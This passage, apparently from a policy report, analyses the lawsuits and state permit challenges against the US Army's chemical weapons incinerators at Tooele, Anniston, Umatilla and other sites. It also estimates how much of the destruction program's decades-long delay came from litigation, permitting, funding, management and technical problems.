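The plaintiffs offered evidence on three newer technologies, which broke down agent with hot gas, molten metal or electrochemical oxidation. Each had destroyed only small amounts of live nerve agent in a laboratory, and nobody had tried any of them on munitions like Tooele's. The companies' designs allowed at least three years to set them up at Aberdeen and Newport, which stored only steel containers of agent. An Army expert estimated that Tooele would take 6.5 years. The plaintiffs answered that the Army could adapt the existing plant and modify its permit instead of applying for a new one, and they cited company estimates of about four years. They also suggested using incineration alongside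 the newer technologies, which were largely untested on explosives.

Campbell described the plaintiffs' dioxin experts as "also highly qualified" but ruled for the Army without deciding which side's experts were right. The Supreme Court had held in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on its own qualified experts, even if a court would find the others more persuasive. Even the most optimistic schedule for the new technologies meant several years of extra storage, and she could not say that the Army was wrong to think this too risky.

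The plaintiffs' better argument was that the court should not defer to a document prepared for litigation. On July 13, 1996, two months after they sued, an Army general signed a finding that no new information required a supplement to the impact statements. The finding relied on an 84-page report that the Army had apparently finished the day before and first made public as an exhibit in the case. Campbell said she was "not blind to the adversarial context" but deferred anyway, partly because the Supreme Court had deferred in *Marsh* to a similar report completed months after that suit began. An agency accused of ignoring new information can therefore fix much of the weakness in its case after it is sued.

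The PCB claim also failed, though the evidence against it was thinner. The plaintiffs cited studies suggesting that no incinerator could destroy 99.9999 percent of PCBs at concentrations below 100 parts per million. A plant manager testified that, by his calculations, the furnace would meet the standard at concentrations as low as 300 parts per million. His testimony did not address lower concentrations, but the plaintiffs had the burden of proof. The judge also dismissed the nuisance claim because the plaintiffs had not described any injury to themselves beyond what the general public would suffer.

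### The second request and the first appeal

The plaintiffs appealed on October 11, 1996, and a week later asked the Tenth Circuit appeals court to halt the plant during the appeal. The court refused on December 6. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. Department of the Army* (1996), it did so because the plaintiffs relied mainly on new evidence, which a trial court should hear first, and because they undercut their claim of urgency by waiting almost two months after learning of the events they cited.

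They returned to Campbell in January 1997. By the time she heard the evidence in March, the plant had a record of its own, and three incidents had forced it to stop:

- On August 23, 1996, the day after burning began, sarin got into the enclosures around two air filters. The plant stopped processing rockets when it confirmed the leak the next day, and resumed on August 30.
- On September 18, about eight ounces of decontamination fluid leaked through hairline cracks in a concrete floor into an electrical room.
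- On January 26, 1997, sarin vapor entered an empty observation corridor after a control room operator broke procedure. The plant resumed only after the state approved.

None of these faults injured anyone. The plaintiffs also had a letter from the plant's former general manager, who compared its management to what had preceded the Three Mile Island and *Challenger* accidents. He had written it shortly after EG&G fired him, and he later testified that the plant was safe. Campbell believed his testimony and accepted an expert's view that such faults are normal when a complex incinerator starts up. She refused the second injunction on March 24.

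The Army's position had strengthened since August because it had already destroyed 11,472 rockets, 38 percent of the depot's sarin rockets, and was destroying the most dangerous weapons first. The risk analyst calculated that a year's delay would roughly double the risk to people nearby. Campbell also treated the statutory deadline as evidence that the public had an interest in prompt destruction. A deadline in a chip destruction statute could help the government in the same way, even if the statute did not exempt the work from any environmental law.

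In High Country News' *Shutdown attempts go up in smoke*, Craig Williams, who led the Chemical Weapons Working Group, said, "Nobody wants to listen to us." An official of Utah's environmental agency said people in Tooele County strongly supported the plant.

### "Maximum protection" and the state permit

The Tenth Circuit upheld the first refusal on April 22, 1997, and also upheld the dismissal of several other claims. These rulings limited what opponents could argue in federal court. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. Department of the Army* (1997) summarizes them.

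The plaintiffs argued that incineration violated the "maximum protection" clause of section 1412, but the court held that the defense act gave private parties no express or implied right to sue over the clause. They also sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review final agency action, roughly a completed decision with legal consequences. The court held that the Army's actions at Tooele were not final agency action. Congress had therefore set a demanding safety standard, but the groups that wanted to enforce it could not get a court to consider whether the Army had met it. Congress could put a similar standard in a chip destruction statute without creating a new ground for lawsuits, as long as the statute did not include a right to sue, though people who distrust the agency would have good reason to object.

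The plaintiffs also invoked the part of RCRA that lets citizens sue over an imminent hazard. The court saw this as a collateral attack on Utah's permit, an attempt to undo the state's decision by suing outside the process the law provides for challenging it. RCRA does not allow such attacks on permits issued by EPA or by a state acting under its authority. Opponents of a permit had to contest it through the state, and the Utah plaintiffs had already started proceedings before the state's Solid and Hazardous Waste Control Board. Opponents of the permits at Anniston and Umatilla also went through state bodies and state courts.

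A Clean Water Act claim also failed. The act bans discharging chemical warfare agents into navigable waters, and the plaintiffs argued that the ban covered agent leaving the smokestack. The court thought this reading would lead to irrational results and conflict with the Clean Air Act.

### The trial and the final ruling

The case went to trial on the remaining claims, and Campbell ruled for the Army on April 14, 2000, almost four years after the suit began. Her main findings, as listed in the Department of Justice's *Federal Court Approves Weapons Destruction at Utah Facility* (2000), were that the incinerators posed no imminent or substantial endangerment to health, that the plaintiffs had not shown that any violations were continuing or likely to recur, and that they had not proved any breach of TSCA. A RCRA endangerment claim had evidently survived the 1997 appeal in some form, probably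 because it now concerned how the contractor ran the plant rather than whether Utah should have permitted it.

The plaintiffs set out their objections in the Chemical Weapons Working Group's *appeal filed on chemical weapons incinerator ruling* (2000). Their lawyer, Mick Harrison, said that Campbell had looked for proof of injury when RCRA requires only that a plant may cause harm. The act's wording supports his point, since it covers waste that "may present" an endangerment. The groups also complained that the judge never ruled on the Army's duty to minimize releases. They said they had shown that the stack emitted substances the Army could not identify, which set off the agent alarms.

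On May 8, 2000, 24 days after the ruling, the plant shut down because of a release of live agent, and it was still shut in mid-June. The release gave the plaintiffs another argument. By their account, Campbell had repeatedly written that there was no evidence of agent leaving the stack. But the release happened too late to be in the trial record, so the appeals court would not consider it.

Department of Justice lawyers defeated requests to halt the plant during this appeal. In March 2003, the Tenth Circuit upheld Campbell's ruling in *Chemical Weapons Working Group, Inc. v. United States Department of Defense* (2003). In one of the incidents at issue, in 1998, workers accidentally fed a bomb containing nerve agent into a furnace. The plaintiffs said that agent had escaped, and the Army said that only a harmless byproduct had. According to the Associated Press' *Court Upholds Safety of Chemical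 Weapons Incinerator* (2003), the judges described all the specific claims as "discrete past incidents of alleged misconduct" and noted that the plant had improved its procedures after each incident. An operator that corrects each fault afterward is therefore hard to sue successfully, even if new faults keep appearing.

### Shipments from Germany and from Indiana

Two of the other cases concerned transport. In one, Greenpeace challenged a joint US and German operation in 1990 to move old chemical weapons from Germany to Johnston Atoll for burning, arguing that the Army had not complied with NEPA. The federal court in Hawaii refused a preliminary injunction on September 28 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Greenpeace, U.S.A. v. Stone*, 1990).

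The second dispute arose at Newport, where the Army neutralized VX instead of incinerating it but was still sued over where to send the resulting liquid waste, called hydrolysate. A litigation list from the U.S. Army includes a citizen suit of July 2003 over its plan to send the waste to a commercial plant in Ohio. By 2007, the Army was sending it to Texas instead. Plaintiffs including the Sierra Club, the Chemical Weapons Working Group, community groups and several individuals sued on May 8, 2007, in *Sierra Club v. Gates*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana. The judge refused to stop the shipments on August 3. The U.S. Army's *Court Rules in Army's Favor in the Newport Hydrolysate Shipments Case* reported that he later granted the Army summary judgment, a ruling without trial because no important facts are in dispute.

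### Anniston and the four-site suit

In Alabama, Families Concerned About Nerve Gas Incineration sued the Army and its contractor, Westinghouse, over the Anniston plant. Both defendants moved for summary judgment, and Judge Proctor addressed their motions in *Families Concerned v. U.S. Dept. of Army* (2005). The plant burned weapons from August 2003 until it finished in 2011.

In 2003, twenty organizations filed a larger suit in Washington, D.C., over all four mainland incinerators (Anniston, Pine Bluff, Tooele and Umatilla). The main account of the case is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. United States Department of Defense* (2009). On August 4, 2003, the plaintiffs asked the court to keep Anniston from starting. Four days later, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson refused both a restraining order and a preliminary injunction.

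The rest of the case concerned whether the Army had to supplement its impact statements. The plaintiffs' best argument was that the Army had by then picked neutralization for the other four mainland sites, which they said amounted to admitting that alternatives to burning existed. They also raised newer findings on toxicity, problems with the agent monitors, and mercury in some of the mustard agent. The Army had updated its studies one site at a time, in short internal reviews, and the plaintiffs argued that this hid the combined effect of four incinerators.

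Judge Richard Eaton ruled for the Army on August 19, 2009. He held that the Army had taken a "hard look" at the new information, relying on five Army reviews between 1996 and 2003 and on outside experts, including the National Research Council. He also held that the Army's refusal to write a supplement was not arbitrary or capricious, because he found nothing to suggest that the alternatives would be significantly better for the environment. Two studies had found that the alternatives and incineration had similar effects, and the neutralization plants would also emit some dioxins and metals. The Army estimated that Anniston would raise the daily dioxin dose of the most exposed person by less than 0.2 percent.

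Eaton answered the argument about the Army's choices by writing that the four neutralization sites generally held agent in bulk containers, while the incineration sites held rockets and mines with explosives in them. His description of the neutralization sites was right for Aberdeen and Newport but wrong for Pueblo and Blue Grass, which stored munitions. Another passage of the same ruling lists those two sites as suitable places to test new methods on assembled weapons. The mistake probably did not change the result. Neither plant had begun destroying weapons by 2009, so nobody had yet shown that neutralization worked on munitions at full scale.

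Williams told the Associated Press, in *Judge tosses chemical weapons incineration suit*, that after six years of litigation the ruling rested on outdated information. The criticism has some merit. The most recent of the five reviews was from June 2003. The Army had also left Tooele and Umatilla out of its program for testing alternatives, because tests could not begin before January 2006 and it expected to have destroyed most or all of the assembled weapons at both sites by then. Eaton accepted that explanation in 2009. But Umatilla did not start destroying weapons until the second half of 2004, so the forecast was almost certainly wrong there.

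The court did have some newer evidence. In 2007 it let the plaintiffs add material to the record over the defendants' objection, including a study of mercury emissions at Tooele that the Army had completed that September, after public comment. The parties filed further briefs until March 2008. They had also paused the case in 2005 for settlement talks, which failed. The plaintiffs' bigger problem was that the plants kept running during the case. By the time Eaton ruled, the Army had destroyed more than half of the national stockpile, so a new study could affect much less of it. He recognized that the storage risk at Tooele had fallen as weapons were destroyed, but he accepted the contractor's view that the remaining weapons were still dangerous, without a new calculation of the risk.

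### Time lost to the federal cases

The table shows the dated requests to stop work connected with the mainland sites.

| Request | Filed | Refused | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Tooele's first burns with agent | June 12, 1996 | August 13, 1996 | The Army waited by agreement |
| Halt Tooele during the appeal | October 18, 1996 | December 6, 1996 | Burning had begun |
| Second injunction at Tooele | January 11, 1997 | March 24, 1997 | Burning had begun |
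| Keep Anniston from starting | August 4, 2003 | August 8, 2003 | The plant was about to start |
| Stop shipments of Newport waste | May 8, 2007 (date of suit) | August 3, 2007 | Shipments had begun |

No federal court in these cases ordered destruction to stop, even temporarily. At Anniston, the request could have delayed the start by four days at most. At Tooele, 48 days passed between Utah's approval and the ruling, and the plant started nine days later. The Army may have spent some of this time on preparations it had to make anyway.

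Those weeks came at the end of the 14 months between Tooele's first surrogate burn and its first burn with agent, so the permit accounts for closer to 12 of the 14 months. The suit could not have delayed the plant before June 26, because the Army did not have the state's permission to burn agent until then.

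## Challenges to the state permits at Anniston and Umatilla

In 1997 the Tenth Circuit held that opponents could not use a federal suit against the Army to undo a state's permit. In Alabama and Oregon, opponents challenged the state agencies that had issued the permits. No state court stopped the burning either, but in 2007 an Oregon judge ordered the state to reconsider whether the Umatilla plant was using the best method for some of its waste, which was more than opponents won in any of the federal suits.

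In a permit challenge, the state is the defendant, though the Army and its contractor usually join in to defend the permit. The case starts before a state board or trial court, which applies state law. The challengers have to show that the agency broke its own rules or lacked the evidence for a finding it had to make. They do not have to prove that the plant will injure them, as the Tooele plaintiffs had to when they sought an injunction. If the challengers succeed, the usual remedy is a remand, an order sending the decision back to the agency. The agency may reach the same result again for better reasons, and the permit can stay in force while it reconsiders.

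### Anniston: four and a half years of review

The Alabama Department of Environmental Management (ADEM) issued the Anniston permits on June 19, 1997. Thirteen days later, two citizens' groups, Families Concerned About Nerve Gas Incineration and Serving Alabama's Future Environment, challenged them before the Alabama Environmental Management Commission. *Families Concerned About Nerve Gas Incineration v. ADEM* (Crawley 2002), the final opinion of the state's Court of Civil Appeals, describes what followed. A hearing officer took five weeks of testimony over three years and recommended approving the permits unchanged. The commission agreed in June 2000, and the Montgomery Circuit Court upheld its decision in January 2001. The appeals court issued an opinion that October, withdrew it when asked for a rehearing, and replaced it on January 11, 2002, with one that upheld the permits.

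By then the groups were making two arguments, neither of which was about the Army's choice of incineration over other methods. The first concerned the permits' limit on cancer risk, which required that emissions add no more than one in 100,000 to a person's lifetime risk, even in the worst case. Alabama had taken this figure from EPA guidance without adopting it as a formal rule, which would have required public notice and comment. The groups said the figure was therefore invalid and the permits void.

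Alabama law exempts policy statements that an agency makes in a "contested case", a trial-like proceeding about particular parties' rights. Permit decisions count as contested cases. The court found no clear answer in six Alabama precedents, so it looked to Georgia and Iowa, whose statutes Alabama had copied. It held that the figure was not a binding rule because the state remained free to depart from it.

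Gerald Hardy, who had run the state's hazardous-waste branch, gave the best support for this. He testified that EPA had begun requiring these risk assessments only in May 1993 and kept changing its guidance while Alabama processed the application. His staff, he said, were trying "to hit a moving target". They froze the method at one date so that the Army could finish the assessment, then required the Army to redo it under current guidance before starting the plant. Defense officials complained that states changed their requirements midway, but by Hardy's account some of the changes in Alabama began with EPA.

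The court also reasoned, less convincingly, that the figure did not apply generally because Alabama had no other chemical weapons site. But it acknowledged that the state had used the same figure in other hazardous-waste permits. Two of the five judges agreed only with the result.

Second, the groups argued that the plant's contingency plan had to cover dangers outside the depot as well as inside it. The court said that it did. The Army had coordinated with local police, fire departments and hospitals, and a federal program had given Calhoun County more than $30 million for emergency preparation. But the Army had no authority over local officials, and Crawley refused to read the state's rule as requiring the Army to guarantee that they were ready.

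The Army kept building the plant throughout the case. The final ruling came a year before the plant finished testing and 19 months before it burned its first weapons, so the challenge cannot explain the late start. Emergency planning, the subject of the second argument, did cause delay later. The finished plant stood idle in 2003 because local officials had not agreed to the emergency plans for schools and residents. Those officials affected the schedule more than the groups that sued over the plans.

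### Oregon's best-available-technology finding

Oregon law required more of its regulators. Before the state can permit a new plant to treat hazardous waste, its Environmental Quality Commission must find that the plant "uses the best available technology" and will have no major adverse effect on public health, safety or the environment. The Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group that later represented the challengers, called the technology requirement unique to Oregon.

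The statute does not define "best". Papers that the Oregon Environmental Quality Commission (2008) used at an August meeting list the seven criteria it had developed to compare incineration with other methods:

- the type, quantity and toxicity of emissions
- the risk of a release from a catastrophe or breakdown
- the safety of operations
- how fast the method could destroy the stockpile
- the use of natural resources
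- the time needed to test the method and get it running, including the effect on storage risk
- cost

The fourth and sixth criteria favored whichever method was ready soonest, which in 1997 was incineration. Because of them, Oregon's decision included the same comparison between burning and waiting that had helped the Army in federal court. A challenger later asked what legal basis the state had for considering cost. The state replied that it had looked to federal definitions of best available technology, which include cost.

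### From the 1997 permit to the 2007 remand

The commission approved the Umatilla permit on February 10, 1997, after four public hearings and seven work sessions. G.A.S.P., a group from nearby Hermiston, sued that year with the Sierra Club and others in the Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland. The court reviewed the permit on the commission's record and did not let the challengers cross-examine witnesses or add evidence. It sent one point back to the commission, which clarified in March 1999 that incineration was the best technology even without the carbon filters it had ordered for the exhaust. Judge Michael Marcus upheld that conclusion in June 2000, according to the East Oregonian's *Judge rules against GASP* (2000).

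Oregon's Court of Appeals reversed in March 2005, in *G.A.S.P. v. Environmental Quality Commission* (Edmonds, 2005). The court denied the challengers a trial-like hearing before the commission, because the commission's hearings served the public as a whole and did not decide anyone's individual rights. But when an agency has held no such hearing, Oregon law lets the parties build their record in the trial court, so the challengers were entitled to question the consultants whose reports the commission had relied on and to present evidence of events after 1997.

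This was a substantial victory, but the plant had already started. The commission had authorized burning in August 2004, and the appeals court had refused to suspend the permit that September.

Meanwhile, the challengers had asked the state to revoke the permit. The state refused in July 2000, and they sued again. According to *G.A.S.P. v. Eqc* (Haselton, 2008), they tried to get expert testimony about the plant's agent monitors from an Army employee named Cramer. The Army said its regulations barred him from testifying, and an Army lawyer said Cramer would do so "at his own peril". Marcus ruled that federal whistleblower law overrode the regulations, but Cramer still declined because he feared for his job.

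In July 2004 Marcus left the permit in place but ordered the state to add protection for workers who reported hazards, according to the Associated Press' *Judge*. The state also had to pay part of the challengers' legal costs. It appealed, arguing that the challengers had not really won, but lost in October 2008.

Marcus ruled on the original permit on April 17, 2007. He found that the plant had changed since 1997 and that there was new evidence, and he told the state to reconsider three matters. The table gives the state's response to each. It draws on the state's 2008 papers and the Oregon Environmental Quality Commission's *Petition for reconsideration* (2010), and for the trial burn it also draws on an Army press release, *Oregon Judge Rules for Army in Incineration Lawsuit* (Mahall, 2009).

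| Matter sent back | What had changed since 1997 | The state's response |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary waste, such as protective suits and used filter carbon | The Army gave up the separate incinerator intended for it | Found in September 2007 that burning it in two of the other furnaces was best |
| Carbon filters | An extra safeguard had become essential to the plant's operation | Staff asked the commission in August 2008 to make the filters part of its finding |
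| Mustard in containers with high mercury | Tests found more mercury than the Army's application had reported | Took up the question in 2008 and approved a trial burn |

A finding can become outdated as a plant improves, as happened with the filters. Rockets contained enough cadmium that the plant could have burned only two to four an hour if regulators measured emissions before the filters. In 2004 the commission let the Army measure after the filters, which allowed much faster burning. It called the filters integral to the plant but did not revise its 1997 finding that incineration without them was the best available technology.

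### What the 2007 ruling changed in practice

The ruling did not interrupt the destruction of nerve agent. *Judge orders review of weapons incineration* (Dworkin, 2007) quoted the challengers' lawyer, Mick Harrison, as doubting that the plant could start on mustard until the state had reconsidered. That restriction mattered because mustard made up more than 60 percent of the depot's agent by weight, but the Army was leaving it until last. The plant finished its sarin in July 2007 and began burning VX that October. As of August 2008, it was scheduled to start on mustard in October 2009. The state thus had about two and a half years to make its new findings before waiting for them could delay the work.

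The commission used much of that time. The Tri-City Herald reported that the commission had committed to finishing the filter and mustard findings by August 2008, well over a year after the ruling. On November 13, 2007, before those findings were due, G.A.S.P. and its allies sued over the new secondary-waste finding and asked for an order requiring a decision on mustard, according to minutes that the Oregon Environmental Quality Commission (2008) reviewed in February. The commission approved the furnaces for secondary waste again in June 2008. At that meeting, one commissioner felt uneasy about the plant's risk assessment but voted to accept it, remarking that the Army could not leave the weapons there forever.

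The choice about mustard was more open. State staff told the commission in June 2008 that the plant was considering incineration, chemical neutralization and a detonation chamber. The mercury in the mustard probably came from containers that nobody had cleaned properly before filling them in the 1940s. Burning cannot destroy mercury, so the plant has to capture it from the exhaust. Richard Condit, a lawyer for the challengers, argued that the mercury undermined the original plan to rely on incineration.

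On October 31, 2008, the challengers sued over the state's temporary authorization for a trial burn of mustard agent with elevated mercury. They argued that safer methods were readily available, that the state had let the plant operate without a Clean Air Act permit, and that nobody had adequately analyzed the waste. According to Mahall, Marcus heard three days of testimony and argument starting on October 26, 2009, and ruled for the state on every count. Radio reporter Anna King said that Marcus deferred to the state's judgment that incineration was the best technology.

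The challengers had a better case on mustard than on rockets. Courthouse News' *Chemical Weapons Incineration Sparks Donnybrook In Court* reported that they wanted the state to neutralize the mustard, as the Army had done with bulk mustard at Aberdeen. Umatilla's mustard was also in bulk, in 2,635 one-ton containers without explosives. The reason Judge Eaton gave in the August 2009 federal ruling for distinguishing the incineration sites from the neutralization sites therefore did not apply to it. But Umatilla already had a working incinerator and no neutralization plant, so the commission's two criteria about time still favored burning.

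The remand does not appear to have delayed destruction of the mustard agent. By October 27, 2009, the plant had destroyed almost 41 percent of the depot's agent, which was more than all its nerve agent, so it had evidently begun on mustard by the month scheduled in 2008. That schedule may have allowed extra time for the mercury problem, but the Army would have had to deal with the mercury even without the remand. Tooele was under no such order, yet in 2008 it was burning only mustard with no more than one part per million of mercury while engineers designed a filter for the rest.

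The state did change its mind on one smaller point. In 2007 it had favored grinding used filter carbon to a fine powder before burning it. After a later reconsideration, it decided in February 2010 that the metal parts furnace, which was still an incineration method, was the best technology.

### Did state law give challengers more purchase than NEPA?

Oregon's commission could not lawfully permit the plant unless it found the plant's technology to be the best available, whereas NEPA lets an agency study a better method and then reject it. This difference also affected who had to provide evidence. Eaton ruled against the plaintiffs in the four-site case partly because, in words quoted by the Associated Press, they had not shown that "alternatives to incineration are readily available". In Oregon, the state needed evidence for its own finding before it could issue the permit.

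The rules on evidence probably mattered as much. The 2005 appeal let the challengers use a decade of later events against a 1997 decision, including the discovery of mercury and the Army's changes to its design. In the NEPA cases, the federal judges accepted the Army's internal reviews of later changes as sufficient.

Suing in a state forum did not by itself give challengers this advantage. In Alabama, they got the trial-like hearing that Oregon's challengers were denied, and they still lost at every stage. The state had to set conditions "necessary to protect human health or the environment", a standard that left the choice of conditions largely to the regulator. On appeal, the Alabama challengers were left arguing about how the state had adopted a number and how to read its rule on contingency plans.

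Even in Oregon, the legal advantage had little effect on how the Army destroyed the weapons. A judge there asks only whether a reasonable person could have made the agency's finding, which is close to the deference federal judges gave the Army. The Army said in a press release that all six suits at Umatilla had been dismissed or decided in its favor. That leaves out the whistleblower order and the 2007 remand, but no ruling made the Army replace incineration.

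A law like Oregon's could cause more trouble for chip destruction if the waste counted as hazardous. Under the draft treaty, an international body would approve the destruction methods, but the state would still have to find that the chosen method was the best available. If engineers later changed the shredding process or added a furnace, opponents could argue that the finding no longer covered the plant.

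## How much of the delay came from lawsuits, permits and other causes

Lawsuits delayed the program by weeks, and permits delayed individual plants by anywhere from a few months to about two years. Together these delays account for only a small part of the program's overrun of almost 29 years. About 40 percent of the overrun came after 2011, when only Pueblo and Blue Grass still had weapons, and the Army never built an incinerator at either depot that a court could have stopped. Much of the earlier delay came from initial schedules that were too short, equipment that broke or worked slowly, and the tests that Congress required at Johnston Atoll. Opponents of incineration affected the schedule a great deal, but mostly through Congress and state governments.

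### GAO's cost table

The closest thing to an official breakdown is a GAO table from September 2003 that shows how much delays since 2001 had added to costs at the five incineration sites. It uses Army data as of March 2003 and gives one cause for each site. The last column below converts the costs into time, using the Army's figure of about $10 million per month of delay.

| Site | Cause given | Added cost | Share | Approximate months |
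|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine Bluff | Funding | $90 million | 35% | 9 |
| Tooele | Incident during operation | $75 million | 29% | 7.5 |
| Anniston | Environmental permitting | $45 million | 18% | 4.5 |
| Johnston Atoll | Funding | $26 million | 10% | 2.6 |
| Umatilla | Environmental permitting | $20 million | 8% | 2 |
| Total | | $256 million | 100% | 25.6 |

Permitting therefore accounts for $65 million, or about 25 percent. Funding accounts for $116 million (45 percent) and the Tooele incident for the remaining 29 percent. In that incident, in July 2002, a worker accidentally touched nerve agent during routine maintenance. Investigators found that some safety procedures were inadequate and that workers had not followed others, and the plant stayed shut until March 2003. The shutdown lasted about eight months, close to the 7.5 in the table, so the monthly figure seems about right. GAO's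 *Chemical Demilitarization* (2007) gives a similar figure of $9.5 million a month.

The table has no row for lawsuits. It covers only about two years of a program that lasted almost four decades, and it leaves out the four neutralization sites. It is incomplete even for those two years, because program officials thought costs had already risen by $1.2 billion since the 2001 estimate, nearly five times the table's total.

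Giving each site a single cause matters most at Anniston, where the finished plant stood idle in 2003 over emergency planning. To meet concerns in Congress, the Army agreed to do four things before starting:

- pressurize schools and community buildings within 12 miles, to keep contaminated air out
- protect people who could not follow emergency instructions, such as unattended children and people with disabilities
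- take over the warning sirens closest to the depot
- adopt EPA's new guidelines on exposure

At the Army's rate, the seven idle months from January to August would have cost about $70 million, more than the permitting delay cost at the same plant. If the table omits this entire cost, adding it would reduce permitting's share to about 20 percent.

The funding delays also began at Anniston. In fiscal year 2002 the Defense Department needed an unbudgeted $40.5 million for extra protective equipment for the communities there, so it took $14.9 million from Pine Bluff and $25.1 million from Johnston Atoll. The cut at Pine Bluff contributed to a one-year delay in construction and testing, which program officials expected to cost $90 million, six times the amount taken from the site.

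Permits account for 25 percent of the delay if the funding delays are blamed on the Defense Department's failure to budget. If the funding delays are instead counted as a result of local safety demands, 71 percent could be attributed to permits and community protection together. The first view is stronger, because GAO had reported weaknesses in Alabama's emergency preparations in July 1996 and again in August 2001, so the Army had years to pay for the equipment without taking money from other plants.

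### Schedules that were too short

The Army's first schedule was a guess about an industrial process that nobody had run at full scale. The table below shows how the estimates grew, based on GAO's reports and, for the final cost, a New York Times article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2023). From 2001 on, the figures cover the whole chemical demilitarization program, including weapons outside the stockpile.

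| Date of estimate | Cost | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | September 1994 |
| 1988 | $3.1 billion | April 1997 |
| 1991 | $6.5 billion | July 1999 |
| 1995 | $11.9 billion | April 2004 |
| 2001 | $24 billion | May 2011, with no date for Pueblo or Blue Grass |
| 2005 | $32 billion | After April 2012 (announced in 2006) |
| 2023 (actual) | Close to $42 billion | July 2023 |

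The 1991 revision is the most useful for separating causes because GAO reported which assumptions had changed. After its experience in Utah, the Army increased the time allowed to get environmental permits for each plant from 16 months in the 1988 plan to 24. It increased the time for testing equipment before operations from 12 months to 16 for plants handling bulk agent and 18 for plants handling several kinds of munitions. Its estimate of the labor needed for this testing across all the plants rose from 76 staff-years to 639. Permits thus added eight months to the plan for each future plant and equipment testing added four to six, though GAO wrote that delays in testing made up a large portion of the delay.

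The new date was still too early because it was based on the plants destroying weapons almost twice as fast as Johnston Atoll had. The goal at Johnston Atoll was 24 rockets an hour, but its best monthly average was 13. The Army later cut its forecast to about ten, but GAO testified in 1995 that the plant had averaged seven since January 1994.

Slow destruction continued to delay the schedule, contributing to the 2001 revision and causing another extension in 2005. By then the Army may have become too cautious in its forecasts, since Umatilla finished destroying one type of rocket by August 2007, about 12 months ahead of the 2005 schedule.

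### The Johnston Atoll trials

Testing at the mainland plants had to wait for the trials at Johnston Atoll, which the Army planned to begin in August 1989 but did not start until July 1990. GAO attributed most of this delay to technical problems and the contractor's difficulty finding staff. It also reported that delays at the atoll had already pushed back construction at three other plants. The trials were supposed to last 16 months but took 31.

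Most of the problems were mechanical. The plant lost 900 hours to unscheduled stoppages in its first test phase. The largest single cause, at 248 hours, was a conveyor that carried scrap out of the furnace for rockets and explosives. Molten aluminum from the rockets hardened on the belt with fiberglass residue and jammed it. Bolts holding the furnace together stretched or broke three times, and salts and rust clogged the equipment that cleaned the exhaust. The Army then lost six more months after someone alleged that welds in critical pipes were defective. Investigators found a limited number of bad welds, which workers fixed.

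During the same period, the Army was also waiting for permits on the mainland. In May 1992 GAO reported delays in two environmental permits and in the Johnston Atoll trials. A faster permit would have let construction start sooner, but the Army still could not have tested a finished plant before the trials ended. Because the delays overlapped, adding up the months lost to each cause would overstate the total, and removing one cause would often have saved less time than the delay attributed to it.

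### Management

The program's leadership changed often. Between 1986 and 2003, oversight moved between the Defense Department and the Army three times, and between offices inside the Army another three. Five people served as the deputy assistant secretary in charge from December 2001 to mid-2003. The program manager's job was vacant for most of a year, and the person who then took it resigned after four months.

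GAO did not estimate how many months of delay this caused, but it gave examples of the effects. Officials made promises to communities that their successors dropped. In August 2002, for instance, one Army office committed nearly $1 million to study an emergency center near Umatilla, but officials began to reconsider after another office took over in 2003. The program also accumulated extra money because of confusion over which funding requests were necessary, so Congress cut its budget.

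Georgetown law professor David Koplow argued in *Train Wreck* (2013) that international law's usual excuses for breaking a treaty, such as impossibility, did not cover the American failure to meet the 2012 deadline. In an NPR report carried by WUFT (2023), he blamed underfunding, poor management and resistance to incineration, and said the program was "never taken as seriously as it should have been".

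The Army also gave its contractors little reason to hurry. It reimbursed their costs and paid them award fees, which from 2003 emphasized safety and environmental compliance. Army officials told GAO that the fees had not controlled the schedule, and in 2006 the Army made schedule one of the criteria for the fees again. The earlier emphasis on safety was reasonable under a law that demanded "maximum protection", and by 2007 no accident in the program had killed anyone. The Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022) quotes Susan Livingstone, an assistant secretary of the Army, telling a House subcommittee in 1991 that "schedule will not be a primary driver for this program". The Army therefore accepted some of the delay for the sake of safety, though not consistently, since schedule pressure had also led it to start building at Tooele too early.

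### Pueblo and Blue Grass

Kingston Reif, a Defense Department official, told Federal News Network that workers at seven of the nine sites had destroyed 90 percent of the stockpile before 2012. Destroying the remaining 10 percent, at Pueblo and Blue Grass, took over eleven more years. These two depots determined when the program ended, even though Blue Grass held only 523 tons of agent, less than any other site.

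Opposition at Blue Grass began before the 1985 law. Local people objected as soon as Army officials proposed burning the weapons there in 1984, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). Craig Williams of the Chemical Weapons Working Group became involved that year after learning that the Army stored the weapons five miles from his house.

Congress supported the opponents of incineration in its defense legislation for fiscal year 1997. It provided $40 million to demonstrate at least two alternatives to incineration for munitions containing explosives. It also barred the Defense Department from spending money to build plants at Pueblo or Blue Grass until 180 days after a report on the alternatives, and took both sites out of the Army's program. Hinton warned in March 1997 that regulators elsewhere might also wait for the report before approving incinerators. When the Senate consented to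 the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, it attached a condition requiring the government to explore alternatives.

The search took about six years. In September 2002 the Defense Department hired a contractor to design a neutralization plant for Pueblo, and in February 2003 it chose neutralization for Blue Grass. Preliminary schedules at the time had Pueblo finishing by April 2010 and Blue Grass by May 2014. Pueblo finished in June 2023, according to PBS's *U.S. set to destroy its last chemical weapons*, and Blue Grass finished that July, 13 and 9 years behind those schedules.

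Most of the delay at both depots therefore came after the government had chosen its method. Some of that delay probably resulted from the choice, since engineers had to design a new kind of plant. Louisville Public Media reported that Blue Grass did not begin destroying weapons until 2019, partly because the program also needed funds for its 16-acre plant.

Incineration also would probably not have been quicker at Blue Grass. Kentucky law required proof that it would be harmless. According to the federal Centers for Disease Control, as GAO reported in 1995, that proof would have taken a 30-year study of disease in the population. A study begun that year would have ended in 2025, two years after neutralization was finished. At Pueblo, incineration might well have been faster, because all four mainland incinerators finished about a decade before Pueblo did.

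Under the 2001 schedule, the incinerators at Tooele, Pine Bluff, Umatilla and Anniston were already going to run past April 2007, so the United States would have needed the first extension of the treaty deadline, from 2007 to 2012, even if Pueblo and Blue Grass had held no weapons. The search for alternatives to incineration, to which the Arms Control Association attributes the extension, is therefore at best part of the reason.

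### Opposition outside the courts

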